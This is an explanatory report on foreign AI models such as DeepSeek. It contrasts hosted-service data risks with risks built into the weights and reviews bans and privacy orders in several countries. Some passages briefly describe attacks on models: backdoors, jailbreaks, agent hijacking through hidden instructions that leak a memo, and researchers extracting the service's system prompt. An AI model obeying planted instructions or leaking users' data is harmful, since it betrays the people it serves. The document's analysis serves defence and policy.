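# Foreign AI models: hosted-service data risks, risks in the weights, and which of them government measures address

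## Apps, programming interfaces and downloadable weights

A foreign AI model, meaning one made by a developer in another country, can reach users in two ways. The developer can keep the model on its own computers and let people send text to it through an app, a website or a programming interface, in which case the developer receives everything they type. The developer can also publish the model as a file that anyone may download and run. It then receives nothing from users, but they take on whatever it trained into the model.

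Governments began to address the risks of both hosted services and downloadable weights in early 2025, after DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released a model called R1. DeepSeek's chat app was for a while the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores, according to SiliconANGLE's *US could ban DeepSeek's app on government devices* (2025), and by that March the US Navy, NASA and several American states had told staff to keep it off their work devices. *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security went further in October 2026 by issuing an exclusion and removal order. Under a 2018 supply-chain law, such an order stops agencies from buying a source's products and makes them remove those in use. A measure that blocks either the hosted service or the downloadable weights can leave the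 other available.

### What a model consists of

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called *weights* or parameters, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. During training, a computer works through enormous quantities of text and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next bit of text. Later rounds of training use examples of good answers, or rewards for them, and strongly influence how the model responds to users, including which requests it declines.

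To run the finished model, a program turns the user's text into numbers and uses the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. None of these steps requires the developer's involvement. They also leave the weights unchanged, so the weights keep no copy of what the user typed. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, a guide for its cloud customers, calls this "stateless". If a copy of a document leaves the building, other software or a person sent it.

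An *open-weight model* is one whose weights the public can download and run. People often call these models open source, which is a little misleading. A programmer can work out what an ordinary open-source program does by reading its code, but nobody can do that with R1's weights, which number 671 billion according to SiliconANGLE. People who download the model can still test it for as long as they like and train it further.

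Training a model further on new data is called *fine-tuning*. A model made by changing another model's weights is a *derivative model*, and it can be hard to tell from its parent by looking at the file. When DeepSeek replaced the preview of its V4-Flash model in July 2026, the new version had the same structure and size. DeepSeek (2026) wrote in its change log that it had redone only the post-training, the later rounds of training that shape how a model answers.

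*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a small model on those of a large one. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek's R1 takes up about 671 gigabytes, so it needs a server full of specialised chips. For smaller machines, DeepSeek released distilled versions with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, built from two existing model families: Llama, from the American company Meta, and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Someone who "runs DeepSeek" on a powerful desktop computer may therefore be running a model that Meta trained first and DeepSeek then trained further on R1's answers. The file name is a poor guide to such a model's *provenance*, the record of which models and data went into it.

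An *agent* is a model connected to tools. Software around the model treats some of its output as commands and carries them out, such as opening a file, running code or fetching a web page. Axios' *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork* (2026) lists Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as agents, and notes that they can run up very large bills because an agent calls its model repeatedly during a task.

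### One memo in four set-ups

A civil servant who wants a one-page summary of a long confidential memo can get one from DeepSeek's weights in at least four ways.

She might paste the memo into DeepSeek's own app. The app is a *hosted service*, meaning that she sends text to a model on someone else's computers. The *operator* is whoever runs those computers, in this case the developer. DeepSeek (2026) names the Hangzhou company as the controller of users' data in its privacy policy, and states that it collects, processes and stores the data in China. It also reserves the right to share the data with its service providers, other companies in its group and, in some circumstances, public authorities. A Chinese company therefore holds the memo, which is subject to Chinese law.

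European data law also applies when a user works in Europe. DeepSeek's policy has a separate section for European users, and the company has appointed a representative there. But IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* points out that the data goes straight from the user to servers in China, with no European company in between. A European regulator can make demands of DeepSeek, but no local company holds the data.

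DeepSeek can also change the app's model at any time. Under its terms of use, it may modify or suspend its services and adjust how they perform, and it promises notice where a change may greatly affect users' rights. The civil servant using the app is exposed to all of the model's trained behaviour, and possibly to filtering by the operator as well. In American Banker's *U.S. government, companies reject DeepSeek; should banks?*, Jason Somrak, a product chief at the software company Oracle, said the app shows an answer and then removes it. The most likely explanation is that the weights produced the answer and a separate filter, which the operator runs, removed it. If so, the app's output is an unreliable guide to what the weights will do elsewhere.

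The second set-up is the programming interface, or API, through which one program sends text to the model and gets an answer. A customer needs an account and a secret key, which DeepSeek's platform terms describe as the credential for calling the interface. Few civil servants would do this by hand. More likely, her ministry has bought a document tool from a local software firm, and the tool calls DeepSeek's interface in the background. She sees only the software firm's logo. The memo passes through that firm's systems to DeepSeek, so two companies can see it, each under its own country's law. DeepSeek's privacy policy doesn't cover her in this case, since it leaves the duty to inform her with the firm that built the tool.

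Two companies can now change the model as well. The software firm can switch to another one, and DeepSeek can put new weights behind an old name, as it has done several times. When it launched V4.1 Flash in 2026, it retired the previous generation and temporarily sent requests under the old model names to the new model, according to its change log (DeepSeek, 2026). That August, it released the finished version of V4-Pro with the note "Model names remain unchanged" (DeepSeek, 2026). The July upgrade of V4-Flash reached only the programming interface, not the app or website. A ministry that tested "DeepSeek" through the app that month could not have been sure that its document tool used the same model. A test of a hosted model can therefore go out of date without the customer doing anything. There is nothing sinister about these changes, and American developers also retire old models.

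In the third set-up, the same weights run on an American cloud. This is *third-party hosting*, in which a company other than the developer runs the open weights on its own machines and so becomes the operator. On Microsoft's cloud, Azure, the customer can pay for the model by the request. Microsoft promises not to share prompts and outputs with the model's provider or train any model on them, so DeepSeek never sees the memo. DeepSeek might still learn that the ministry is a customer, because Microsoft may give contact details and usage volumes to a model's publisher.

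When Microsoft hosts a DeepSeek model, American law applies, along with the law of the place where the servers are, and the customer chooses the broad region. This largely resolves the concern about foreign access for a civil servant in Washington, but for one in Paris or Seoul the operator is still a foreign company, just from a different country. Microsoft can alter the copy on its machines but DeepSeek can't, and for some models the customer can order a fine-tuned version for its own use.

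A model's trained behaviour comes with its weights, so hosting it on American servers does not change that behaviour. In its catalogue entry *DeepSeek V3.1*, Microsoft warns that it and outside researchers found the model "less aligned than other models", with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety tests. Microsoft recommends that customers run their own evaluations and add its content filter, which works outside the weights.

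The last set-up is *self-hosting*, which means running downloaded weights on computers that the user controls. The ministry's technicians download the weights and copy them to an office machine with no outside connection, where the civil servant gets her summary. No outside company sees the memo. Her own country's law applies, and the ministry is responsible for the data, as Microsoft reminds customers who download models from its catalogue. Only the ministry can change the model, so it receives no automatic corrections. The weights still contain everything DeepSeek trained into them, without the filters that DeepSeek or Microsoft might have put around them. If the machine is modest, the model is probably one of the distilled versions, which may not behave like the full-size R1.

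### Cause and path

Outsiders can read a memo entered in the app, but none can read it when the model runs on an office machine, even if the weights are identical. This comparison separates two kinds of risk. *Hosted-service risk* is harm that depends on what the operator can see, keep, pass on or change. *Weights-level risk* is harm from behaviour trained into the model, and it remains wherever the weights run.

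Several risks lie in a model's weights. A *backdoor* is trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model's answers on some subjects may be politically biased. Its training to refuse harmful requests may be so weak that someone can get round its *refusals* with a specially written prompt, called a *jailbreak*. Weak training can also leave an agent open to *agent hijacking*, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page make the agent act against its user.

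The first question about any alleged risk is whether the operator's conduct or the model's training causes it. In principle, this can be tested by having a different operator run the same weights. If the harm goes away, the original operator was the cause. Keeping the operator and changing the weights tests whether the model's training was the cause. The test applies to models from any country. Windows Report's *Microsoft Could Turn to DeepSeek V4 to Cut Copilot Cowork Costs* mentions that Microsoft has reportedly restricted use of Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, because of Anthropic's data retention policies. That is a hosted-service concern about a domestic supplier, and any model on the same retention terms would raise it.

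To work out how to prevent a harm, one has to know both its cause and how it arrives. It can arrive over a network connection, through someone's reliance on the model's output, or through misuse by someone else. Either cause can lead to harm by any of these three routes.

| | Network connection | Reliance on the output | Misuse by someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator's conduct** | The operator keeps the memo and hands it to an authority | The operator filters answers or swaps the model, and the reader doesn't notice | A thief breaks into the operator's stored chats and uses what is there |
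| **Model's training** | A hijacked agent sends the memo to a stranger | The summary leaves out or slants a passage, and a minister acts on it | A criminal gets help that a better-trained model would have refused |

The example of the office machine with no connection can mislead because it both replaces the operator and cuts the network. If the ministry runs the weights itself but leaves the machine online and gives the model tools, the operator is trusted, but a hijacked agent can still send the memo out of the building. Someone who had looked only at the unconnected machine would have attributed that leak to the operator, although it comes from the model's training and only requires a network.

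Running a model offline removes the risks in the first column of the table but leaves those in the other two unchanged. The model can still produce a slanted summary for a minister to read on paper. The risks in the last column can harm people who may never have used the model, and a ministry's controls on its own copy will not stop a criminal who has downloaded another.

### How Microsoft draws the line

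Microsoft has acted on this distinction. On May 8, 2025, its president, Brad Smith, testified to the US Senate's commerce committee, where Senator Jacky Rosen asked how the country should approach AI models from adversaries such as China. According to Tiber Creek Group's summary of the hearing, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Smith answered that Microsoft did not let its employees use the DeepSeek app because of concerns about data security and Chinese propaganda, but that the model was open, so developers could examine it and remove harmful side effects. Alper, who covered the hearing for Reuters, adds that Microsoft also kept the app out of its app store. Microsoft was already offering DeepSeek's R1 model to its cloud customers, which it had announced in *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*. Digital Watch's *Microsoft bans DeepSeek app for staff use* reports that Microsoft called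 this a different matter because customers could host the model on their own servers.

Moving the weights to Azure stops the "data going back to China" that was one of Smith's two concerns, because the operator makes that transfer over a network. His other concern, propaganda, may come partly from filters in the app, which stay behind in Hangzhou, but any slant in the weights moves to Azure with them and can be addressed only by changing the model. Smith told the senators that Microsoft had done this before listing R1. Daily Caller News Foundation quotes him as saying that engineers "changed the code … to remove the harmful side effects". "Code" is imprecise, because a model's slant is in its weights and changing it takes more training. Testing is needed to show how thorough the changes were, and Microsoft's later warning about V3.1 gives some reason to doubt that modification by an American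 company makes a model behave like its American rivals.

Smith's account of the staff ban dates from May 2025. Azure still offered DeepSeek models in the summer of 2026, when its catalogue included Microsoft's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026), both under the heading "Secure and managed by Microsoft", which describes the hosting. That June, Microsoft also told Axios that it was considering a version of DeepSeek V4 as a cheaper, optional model for Copilot Cowork. It said it would run the model entirely on Azure, which addresses the hosted-service risk by keeping customers' data in Microsoft's cloud. It also said it had fine-tuned the model and added safeguards, partly to reduce bias, which is an attempt to address the risk in the weights.

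### Four things called DeepSeek

People often confuse the data risks of hosted services with the risks in the weights, largely because services and weights share a name. "DeepSeek" is a company, a chat app, a programming interface and a family of weights, some of which were adapted from Llama or Qwen. In early 2025, even people who followed the news closely could mistake which model the app used. R1 had made the company famous, but SiliconANGLE reported that the mobile app ran on V3, an earlier model.

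The article in American Banker reports that the security firm SecurityScorecard found weak encryption, possible SQL injection flaws (openings for an attacker to slip commands into a database) and undisclosed data transmissions "in DeepSeek's R1 model". It then reports that R1 failed more than half of another firm's jailbreak tests. The jailbreak result is about the weights, but the other findings can only be about the app and the systems behind it, because weights are numbers and cannot encrypt or transmit data. A bank that took this passage literally might refuse to run R1 on an isolated server for fear of data transmissions that could not happen there, or assume that deleting the app from staff phones had fixed the jailbreak problem.

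People who draft rules have to choose one or more of the four meanings. One US measure for the intelligence agencies, as summarized by the Emerging Technology Observatory, bars "the DeepSeek application, or any successor application or service" from national security systems. That wording covers the app, but it is at best unclear whether it covers downloaded weights on an agency's own server. In March 2025, White House officials treated the meanings as separate decisions. SiliconANGLE reported that they were likely to ban the app on government devices, while discussion of limits on how American cloud companies may offer the models was still at an early stage.

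## What a hosted AI service can do with its users' data

A ban on DeepSeek's app, like the one White House officials were discussing in March 2025, addresses hosted-service risk. That risk has five parts. The operator collects data about its users. It may protect that data badly, in transit or on its servers. It may pass the data to other companies, and a government may compel it to hand the data over. It can also change the model or its answers without telling anyone.

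Poor data security and government access to data need separate evidence. A company can be careless with data that no official ever asks for, or guard data well and still give it to the police when ordered. Some of DeepSeek's critics treat evidence of sloppy programming as proof of spying.

### What DeepSeek collects

Under its current privacy policy, dated February 2026, DeepSeek collects what users type, their account details, their IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection) and identifiers for their devices. It uses prompts to train its models and keeps them for as long as the user has an account, or longer where it has a legal or business reason. The company asks people not to enter sensitive information such as health records. But the Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* (2025) cites a survey by the technology company Cisco in which 37% of respondents had given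 health information to an AI chatbot and 36% had entered information about their work. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Pentagon employees used DeepSeek for several days before the Pentagon blocked the site.

A privacy policy states what a company allows itself to do, which may be more than it does. In early 2025, DeepSeek's policy listed the rhythm of users' typing among the data it collected, which caused some alarm because typing patterns can help identify a person. The company later told South Korea's data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, that it had never collected this data in any country. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025), DeepSeek said it had written the clause while still designing the service. The company has since removed the clause.

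On March 17, 2025, DeepSeek began letting users opt out of having their data used for training, after the Korean regulator objected to the lack of this option. IAPP points out that a regulator cannot easily check from outside whether the company honours these requests.

Details about a device can reveal as much as the prompt. A technique called *fingerprinting* combines phone model, language, network and other small facts to single out one device. NowSecure (2025), an American firm that tests mobile apps, found that DeepSeek's iPhone app collected many such facts, including the device's name, which on many iPhones begins with the owner's name. The firm illustrated the risk with two imaginary people who ask which elements are common in nanoparticles. One looks like a student writing a paper, while the other would interest a spy because they are using a new iPad connected to FirstNet, the American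 network for emergency services. NowSecure admits that the example is contrived and that many other apps collect this kind of data.

Users can limit some of this. Privacy experts in Michigan Public's *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data* (2025) suggested signing up without a Google or Apple account and using a virtual private network to hide one's location. Neither step protects the prompt itself, and the text of a confidential memo usually shows which ministry it came from.

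### Weak encryption and an open database

NowSecure ran the DeepSeek app on real iPhones, monitored its network traffic and reverse-engineered parts of its code. Apple's operating system normally stops apps from sending data over unencrypted connections, but DeepSeek's developers had switched this protection off for the whole app. When a user first opened it, the app sent some registration and device details unencrypted. Anyone along the route could read or alter them, such as someone on the same wireless network or an intruder inside a telecoms company. NowSecure pointed out that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, had broken into American internet providers months earlier.

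The app also used Triple DES, an outdated encryption method, in one place, and the developers had written the key into the app. Anyone who takes the app apart can extract the key, so the encryption protects very little. NowSecure also found usernames and passwords in a file on the phone, although an attacker would generally need the unlocked phone in hand to get them.

These faults are real, but NowSecure's summary goes further than its measurements. The firm warns that prompts may be exposed, although all the chat addresses in its list of those the app contacted use encrypted connections, and the Triple DES code it traced was handling a user ID. The study therefore documents leaked device details and no leaked conversations. NowSecure also sells app testing and invites readers to get in touch, so a second opinion is useful. University of Waterloo's *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses*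 (2025) offers a partial one, in which the university's IT staff report confirming the missing protection for data in transit. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) adds that NowSecure had not finished examining the Android version. By April 2025 DeepSeek had fixed several of the weaknesses described in the foreign press, according to the Korean regulator's findings in Korea JoongAng Daily, so the February results don't reliably describe today's app.

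In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, checked about 30 DeepSeek web addresses for unusual ways in. Within minutes they found a database on DeepSeek's own servers that required no password and accepted commands from an ordinary web browser. One of its tables held more than a million log entries dating back to January 6, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys of the kind that customers' programs use to call the model.

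A log entry records a single event, so a million entries represent far fewer than a million conversations. The researchers listed what was in the database but did not go through the contents. They judged that an intruder could have taken full control of the database and perhaps copied passwords and files from the server. DeepSeek closed the database within half an hour of Wiz's warning, according to the Center for Internet Security. Nobody has said publicly whether an intruder got in before Wiz did.

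This is the best-documented exposure of DeepSeek users' chats. It had nothing to do with the Chinese state, and an operator in any country could make the same mistake. Wiz argued that the immediate dangers in AI come from basic failures like this one and that futuristic threats get too much attention.

### Where the data goes next

When NowSecure monitored DeepSeek's iPhone app, it saw device data going to Volcengine, a cloud platform owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. NowSecure told KrebsOnSecurity that it wasn't clear whether DeepSeek was just renting cloud services or sharing data with ByteDance more widely. The server's location didn't help answer this, since one Volcengine address led to a machine in the United States registered to an American telecoms company. Testing a phone can't show what the operator does with the data after it leaves the device.

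South Korea's regulator demanded documents and published its findings on DeepSeek on April 24, 2025. According to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), the regulator found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States between January 15 and February 15. DeepSeek had neither asked for consent nor mentioned the transfers in its privacy policy. One of the Chinese companies, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, which runs Volcengine, received the text of users' prompts and information about their devices and networks.

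DeepSeek replied that Volcano is legally separate from ByteDance's other operations, and that DeepSeek had used Volcano's cloud services to fix security weaknesses and improve the app. The regulator said neither purpose required sending the prompts. DeepSeek stopped sending them on April 10, and the regulator told it to ensure that those already sent were deleted. DeepSeek also added age checks. It accepted some of the regulator's recommendations and reopened downloads in Korea on April 28 with a Korean-language policy, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

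The regulator estimated that the transfers affected about 1.5 million users, which is probably too high. DeepSeek had roughly 50,000 users a day in Korea over that month, and 50,000 times 30 is 1.5 million. If the regulator calculated the figure this way, it counted anyone who used the app every day as 30 users.

DeepSeek's current policy still gives it considerable freedom to share data. Other companies in its group may use personal data to train models, and DeepSeek may disclose the data in a merger or a sale of the business, so a user's memo could end up with a company the user has never dealt with.

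A report linking DeepSeek to China Mobile, a state-owned phone company that the United States has barred from its market, caused more alarm, though the evidence was weaker. Feroot Security, a Canadian firm, deciphered a heavily disguised script on the login page of DeepSeek's website and found links to China Mobile's systems for checking identities. *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile* (Tau, 2025) reports that the Associated Press then had two academics, Serge Egelman at Berkeley and Joel Reardon at Calgary, check the finding, and they confirmed the links. Neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins from North America, although Reardon thought the code probably ran for some users or some ways of logging in. They didn't analyse the mobile app.

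The code may just be part of a routine identity check. China's Cybersecurity Law requires services such as instant messaging to collect their users' true identities, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University. A phone company is an obvious place to check those identities. This is only a guess, but it fits with the code being in a login page and doing nothing visible for an American.

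The Center for Internet Security called the same code a hidden backdoor, meaning a secret channel in the website's code rather than behaviour trained into the model's weights. In April 2025, according to Radio Free Asia, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that DeepSeek sends American users' information directly to the Chinese Communist Party through infrastructure connected to China Mobile. The tests that the Associated Press described do not support the committee's claim, because they found a possible route for some login data but no traffic on it.

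### What Chinese law lets officials demand

Chinese officials can ask DeepSeek for the data it stores in China, so they don't need a hidden channel to reach it. The statute critics cite most often is the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require such help. Article 16 lets their officers, with the right papers, enter restricted places, question people and examine or take files. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen days' detention or, in serious cases, prosecution.

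The Cybersecurity Law, which China's legislature amended in October 2025, is aimed more directly at companies like DeepSeek. It covers networks operated within mainland China. In CSET's translation, Article 30 requires network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to police and state security agencies that are lawfully protecting national security or investigating crimes. Article 23 requires operators to keep certain network logs for at least six months, so some records must exist for officials to ask about, though the law does not list chat histories among them.

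Sources disagree about how much these laws require. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, called the obligations ill-defined and open-ended. NCSC's *Safeguarding Our Future* (2023), a leaflet from the US government's counterintelligence centre, tells companies that the Cybersecurity Law requires data stored in China to be accessible to the intelligence services. Article 30 is narrower than the leaflet suggests, and the leaflet carries a warning not to rely on it as legal analysis.

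It would be unwise to assume that DeepSeek could refuse a serious request under these laws. The intelligence law does tell agencies to respect human rights, forbids them to abuse their powers or leak personal information, and gives people a right to complain. But its 2017 text mentions only approvals and official documents, and does not require a judge to agree to a demand. A company that wanted to refuse would have to argue that the agency was acting unlawfully, under statutes that define national security very broadly (Carlsson, 2025, *Kinas underrättelselag*). The power also predates the 2017 law, which the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* describes as putting existing practice into writing, along with some significant new principles.

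There appears to be no publicly documented case of the Chinese state obtaining a chatbot user's data from DeepSeek or any other Chinese operator. Even the US Department of Homeland Security wrote about what could happen when it banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies in October 2026. In its notice, as quoted in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026), the department warned that using the service "may result in the transfer of sensitive data" to China, and that this data "could produce actionable intelligence". The department rightly tied this concern to "DeepSeek-hosted instances" of the models.

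The lack of a public case is only weak reassurance, since the law obliges those who help the intelligence agencies to keep quiet about it. IAPP adds that DeepSeek has not been open about how much access Chinese authorities might have to its data. Wccftech's *DeepSeek running in South Korea transferred user data without permission* reports that, according to China's foreign ministry, the government has never asked, and never will ask, AI companies to collect and store user information illegally. But a demand under the National Intelligence Law would be legal in China, so the ministry's statement does not rule out such demands.

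Officials' legal power to demand user data is reason enough for users to be cautious about what they type, because a memo sent today will still be on the server if an official asks for it in two years. But that power alone isn't enough evidence to claim that DeepSeek spies on its users.

### Changes that users can't see

An operator can also alter the answers users receive. It can replace the weights, as DeepSeek has done while keeping the old model names. It can rewrite the *system prompt*, the instructions that it places before the user's text and normally keeps hidden. According to the Center for Internet Security, researchers at the security firm Wallarm tricked DeepSeek's service into revealing its system prompt. The operator can also filter finished answers, which probably explains the vanishing replies in DeepSeek's app.

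Users can see a reply vanish, but not a change to the system prompt or weights. A different answer alone is weak evidence of such a change, because a model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. To detect a change, a customer has to keep a fixed set of questions, ask each of them many times and compare the results over months. Few customers are likely to do this.

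Open weights allow a better test, because anyone with enough computing power can run the published weights and compare their answers with the hosted service's. If the answers differ consistently, the operator has added something or is running a different model. Outsiders cannot run this test on the best models of most leading American developers, whose weights are private, so DeepSeek's service is easier to check in this respect.

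The test can fail because an operator knows a good deal about who is asking and could give the user on FirstNet a different answer from the student. An auditor with an ordinary account would then find nothing wrong. Nobody seems to have caught DeepSeek doing this, and it would be a strange risk for a company with millions of customers, but a customer has no way to rule it out.

The operator can change both the model and the terms with little notice. DeepSeek may announce a new privacy policy just by changing the date at the top of the page, and it recommends that users reread the policy each time they use the service.

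### Do American services differ?

American chatbot developers also collect prompts and train on users' conversations. Nam Seok, who led the Korean investigation, told reporters that ChatGPT and other services send Korean users' data abroad as well. He objected that DeepSeek had neither told users nor asked them, and that, unlike its competitors, it had given them no way to opt out of training. According to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*, the regulator had already examined six large AI services the year before, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, so it had not singled out the Chinese company for inspection.

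The American government can also compel companies to hand over data. Police can obtain stored messages with a warrant. In 2008, Congress allowed intelligence agencies, under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, to make American communications companies help them collect the messages of non-Americans abroad. A court approves the general procedures but not each target. A French civil servant might reasonably ask why she should worry about Chinese AI services and not American ones.

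One reply is that the safeguards differ between the United States and China. An American company can contest a government demand for data before a judge independent of the agency that issued it, and the large companies regularly publish how many demands they receive. China passed a privacy law in 2021, but according to NCSC's summary, it restricts what companies may collect while authorising the state to collect personal data in what the state considers the public interest.

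The other reply is that it matters which government can read the data. A US agency has far more reason to fear a rival power seeing its memos than the US government seeing them. Stewart Baker, a former senior official at the National Security Agency, told the Associated Press that DeepSeek "raises all of the TikTok concerns", and that what people tell a chatbot is likely to matter more for national security than anything they do on TikTok.

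Together, these two replies are convincing for American officials, but less so for everyone else. American law protects the Parisian less than it protects an American, so her trust depends largely on France and the United States staying on good terms. A private citizen in Ohio with no state secrets might reasonably worry more about his local police, who can arrest him, than about a security ministry in Beijing, but a Chinese dissident living in Ohio should worry about Beijing first. None of this excuses an open database, which is equally dangerous for all of them.

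### When someone else runs the weights

If a customer moves from DeepSeek's service to third-party hosting, DeepSeek can't leak new prompts from its servers, send them to Volcengine, hand them to Chinese officials or change the model the customer is using. DeepSeek no longer poses any of the five parts of the risk. NowSecure recommended this move to organisations that wanted the model without the app, naming Microsoft as one possible host, and warned them that any censorship built into the model would remain.

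However, the new host is now the operator and has every power that DeepSeek had. It can keep logs and leave them unprotected. It can pass prompts to its own suppliers, receive a court order, or quietly substitute a smaller model that is cheaper to run. The customer gains a different company under a different law, and perhaps a better contract. A customer who moves from DeepSeek to another host inside China would still be under the same law.

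Chinese intelligence services may be able to obtain data even from an American host. NCSC warns that Chinese law may force Chinese citizens who work for American firms in China to assist those services. A careful customer would therefore ask where the staff who can open the logs work, as well as where the servers are.

If a ministry runs the weights on its own computers, no outside company handles the data, but the ministry's IT department does. The department can read the civil servant's memos if it keeps logs of them. It can also leave a database open as easily as DeepSeek did, quite possibly with fewer security staff to notice.

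Moving also doesn't remove the data that DeepSeek already has. Users can delete their chats or close their accounts, but DeepSeek reserves the right to keep some data for legal and business reasons. If the company has already trained a model on a conversation, deleting the chat will not remove its influence from the weights.

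## Bans and privacy orders aimed at the DeepSeek service

In 2025, privacy regulators and governments acted against DeepSeek's handling of data. Privacy regulators protect everyone in a country, but because they enforce data protection law, they can act only on what a company does with personal data. Governments, as employers, decide which software their own staff may use, and they can reject a product on suspicion alone. Both were worried mainly about the app, but the wording of some measures may also cover downloaded weights.

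### Italy's order to stop processing data

On January 28, 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies that run DeepSeek's service for information. They replied the next day that they had never entered the Italian market, had no plans to, and had removed the app from Italian app stores. They also argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, did not apply to them. The Garante issued an urgent order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the day after they replied.

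The GDPR binds companies outside the EU if they offer services to people inside it. The Garante confirmed that the app was no longer in the app stores, but concluded that DeepSeek was still serving Italians because the website worked for anyone who already had an account. It found that DeepSeek had breached the GDPR by leaving the Garante's main questions unanswered, having no representative in the EU, and providing a privacy policy that existed only in English and did not give a legal ground for each use of data. DeepSeek also stored the data in China, which the Garante treated as a breach of the GDPR's rules on security.

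The Garante's order imposes a "definitive limitation" on DeepSeek's processing of personal data about people in Italy. It took effect immediately and has no end date, although the Garante had not finished investigating. DeepSeek risks fines and a criminal penalty if it disobeys. But the order is addressed to DeepSeek, not to Italian internet providers, so its effect depends largely on whether DeepSeek, which is in China, complies.

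The limitation applies to processing "in the context of the DeepSeek service", which the Garante describes as the app, website, software and related services. It does not cover an Italian company that runs R1 on its own server, because DeepSeek processes no data there. The company itself is responsible under the GDPR for what it does with the data. This scope fits the breaches the Garante lists, which all concern DeepSeek's conduct as an operator rather than what R1 learned in training.

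According to IAPP, the ban was still in force a year later. DeepSeek appointed a European representative in late May 2025, after the Greek regulator compelled it to, but it still stores European users' data in China.

### South Korea's suspension of downloads

South Korea's privacy regulator took a gentler approach and got more cooperation from DeepSeek. It recommended that the company suspend the app during the regulator's investigation. According to The Asia Business Daily, DeepSeek agreed and stopped new downloads on February 15, 2025. However, The Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance* reports that existing users could keep using the app, anyone could use the website, and Koreans with a foreign app store account could still download the app. The regulator said a full ban "could be controversial before its liability is officially determined".

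The suspension therefore did little to protect existing users. DeepSeek kept sending prompts to Volcano Engine until April 10, nearly eight weeks after downloads stopped. The suspension was more useful as pressure, because DeepSeek wanted the Korean market and could not gain new app users there until it satisfied the regulator.

The regulator published its findings on April 24 and again issued recommendations. According to Radio Free Asia, if DeepSeek accepted them within ten days, they would count as an official correction order, and the company would have 60 days to report on its actions. The regulator let DeepSeek decide when to reopen downloads, and the company reopened them on April 28. That November, the regulator presented the case in a government competition for good administration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation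 finding on DeepSeek*.

DeepSeek cooperated with the Korean privacy regulator after telling Italian authorities that European law didn't apply to it. IAPP points to the Korean regulator's reputation as an explanation, since it has previously ordered companies to destroy AI models they had trained on unlawfully collected data. DeepSeek's interest in the Korean market probably mattered too. Goh Hak-su, who chaired the regulator, said the company had told him it considered Korea important.

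Goh also distinguished the service from the weights. In The Asia Business Daily's *Goh Hak-su, Head of the KBO Committee, "DeepSeek intends to comply"* (2025), he called companies' use of open-source AI models "something to be encouraged", but said agencies should watch for security problems. He said this in March, while downloads of the app were still suspended.

### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

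On May 6, 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German stores, stop sending personal data to China or meet the legal conditions for doing so. DeepSeek did none of these, so on June 27 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) notified Apple and Google under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act that the app was illegal content. Platforms must review such notices promptly but may decide to leave the content up, and IAPP reports that both companies declined to remove the app.

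Kamp argued that DeepSeek had violated Article 46 of the GDPR, which sets conditions for transferring personal data out of the EU. The EU has not recognised China's data protection as adequate, so a company that transfers data there needs other safeguards. Kamp said DeepSeek had not convincingly shown that it had any, and that Chinese authorities have extensive rights to access data.

In IAPP's analysis, law professor Théodore Christakis argues that this is the wrong GDPR article. A transfer under the GDPR requires one organisation to pass data to another in a different country, whereas DeepSeek collects the data directly from users. Guidelines from the EU's data protection board give almost exactly this case as an example where the transfer rules don't apply. DeepSeek would still have to process data lawfully and keep it secure, so a regulator would have to rely on those duties instead.

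His objection is strong where a user's prompt goes straight to DeepSeek's servers. It is weaker if DeepSeek hands the prompt to another Chinese company, as it did with Korean users' prompts, because that involves two organisations. Kamp's office referred to "Chinese data processors", but its press release doesn't name any. The Garante avoided the problem by treating storage in China as a security breach under Article 32.

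Christakis also reports that DeepSeek's downloads rose by 960% during the months when regulators were most active. This worldwide figure doesn't measure whether a ban protected people in Italy, but it does show that DeepSeek could grow very quickly without satisfying European regulators, which weakens their threat to shut it out.

### Australia and Taiwan

On February 4, 2025, Stephanie Foster, the head of Australia's Department of Home Affairs, issued a direction on DeepSeek under the security rules for federal bodies. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* reports that it applied to public servants, politicians and their staff. The direction required them to prevent the "access, use or installation" of DeepSeek's products, applications and web services on government systems and devices, and to remove any they found. The department's official *Protective Security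 Directions under the PSPF* still listed the direction in 2026.

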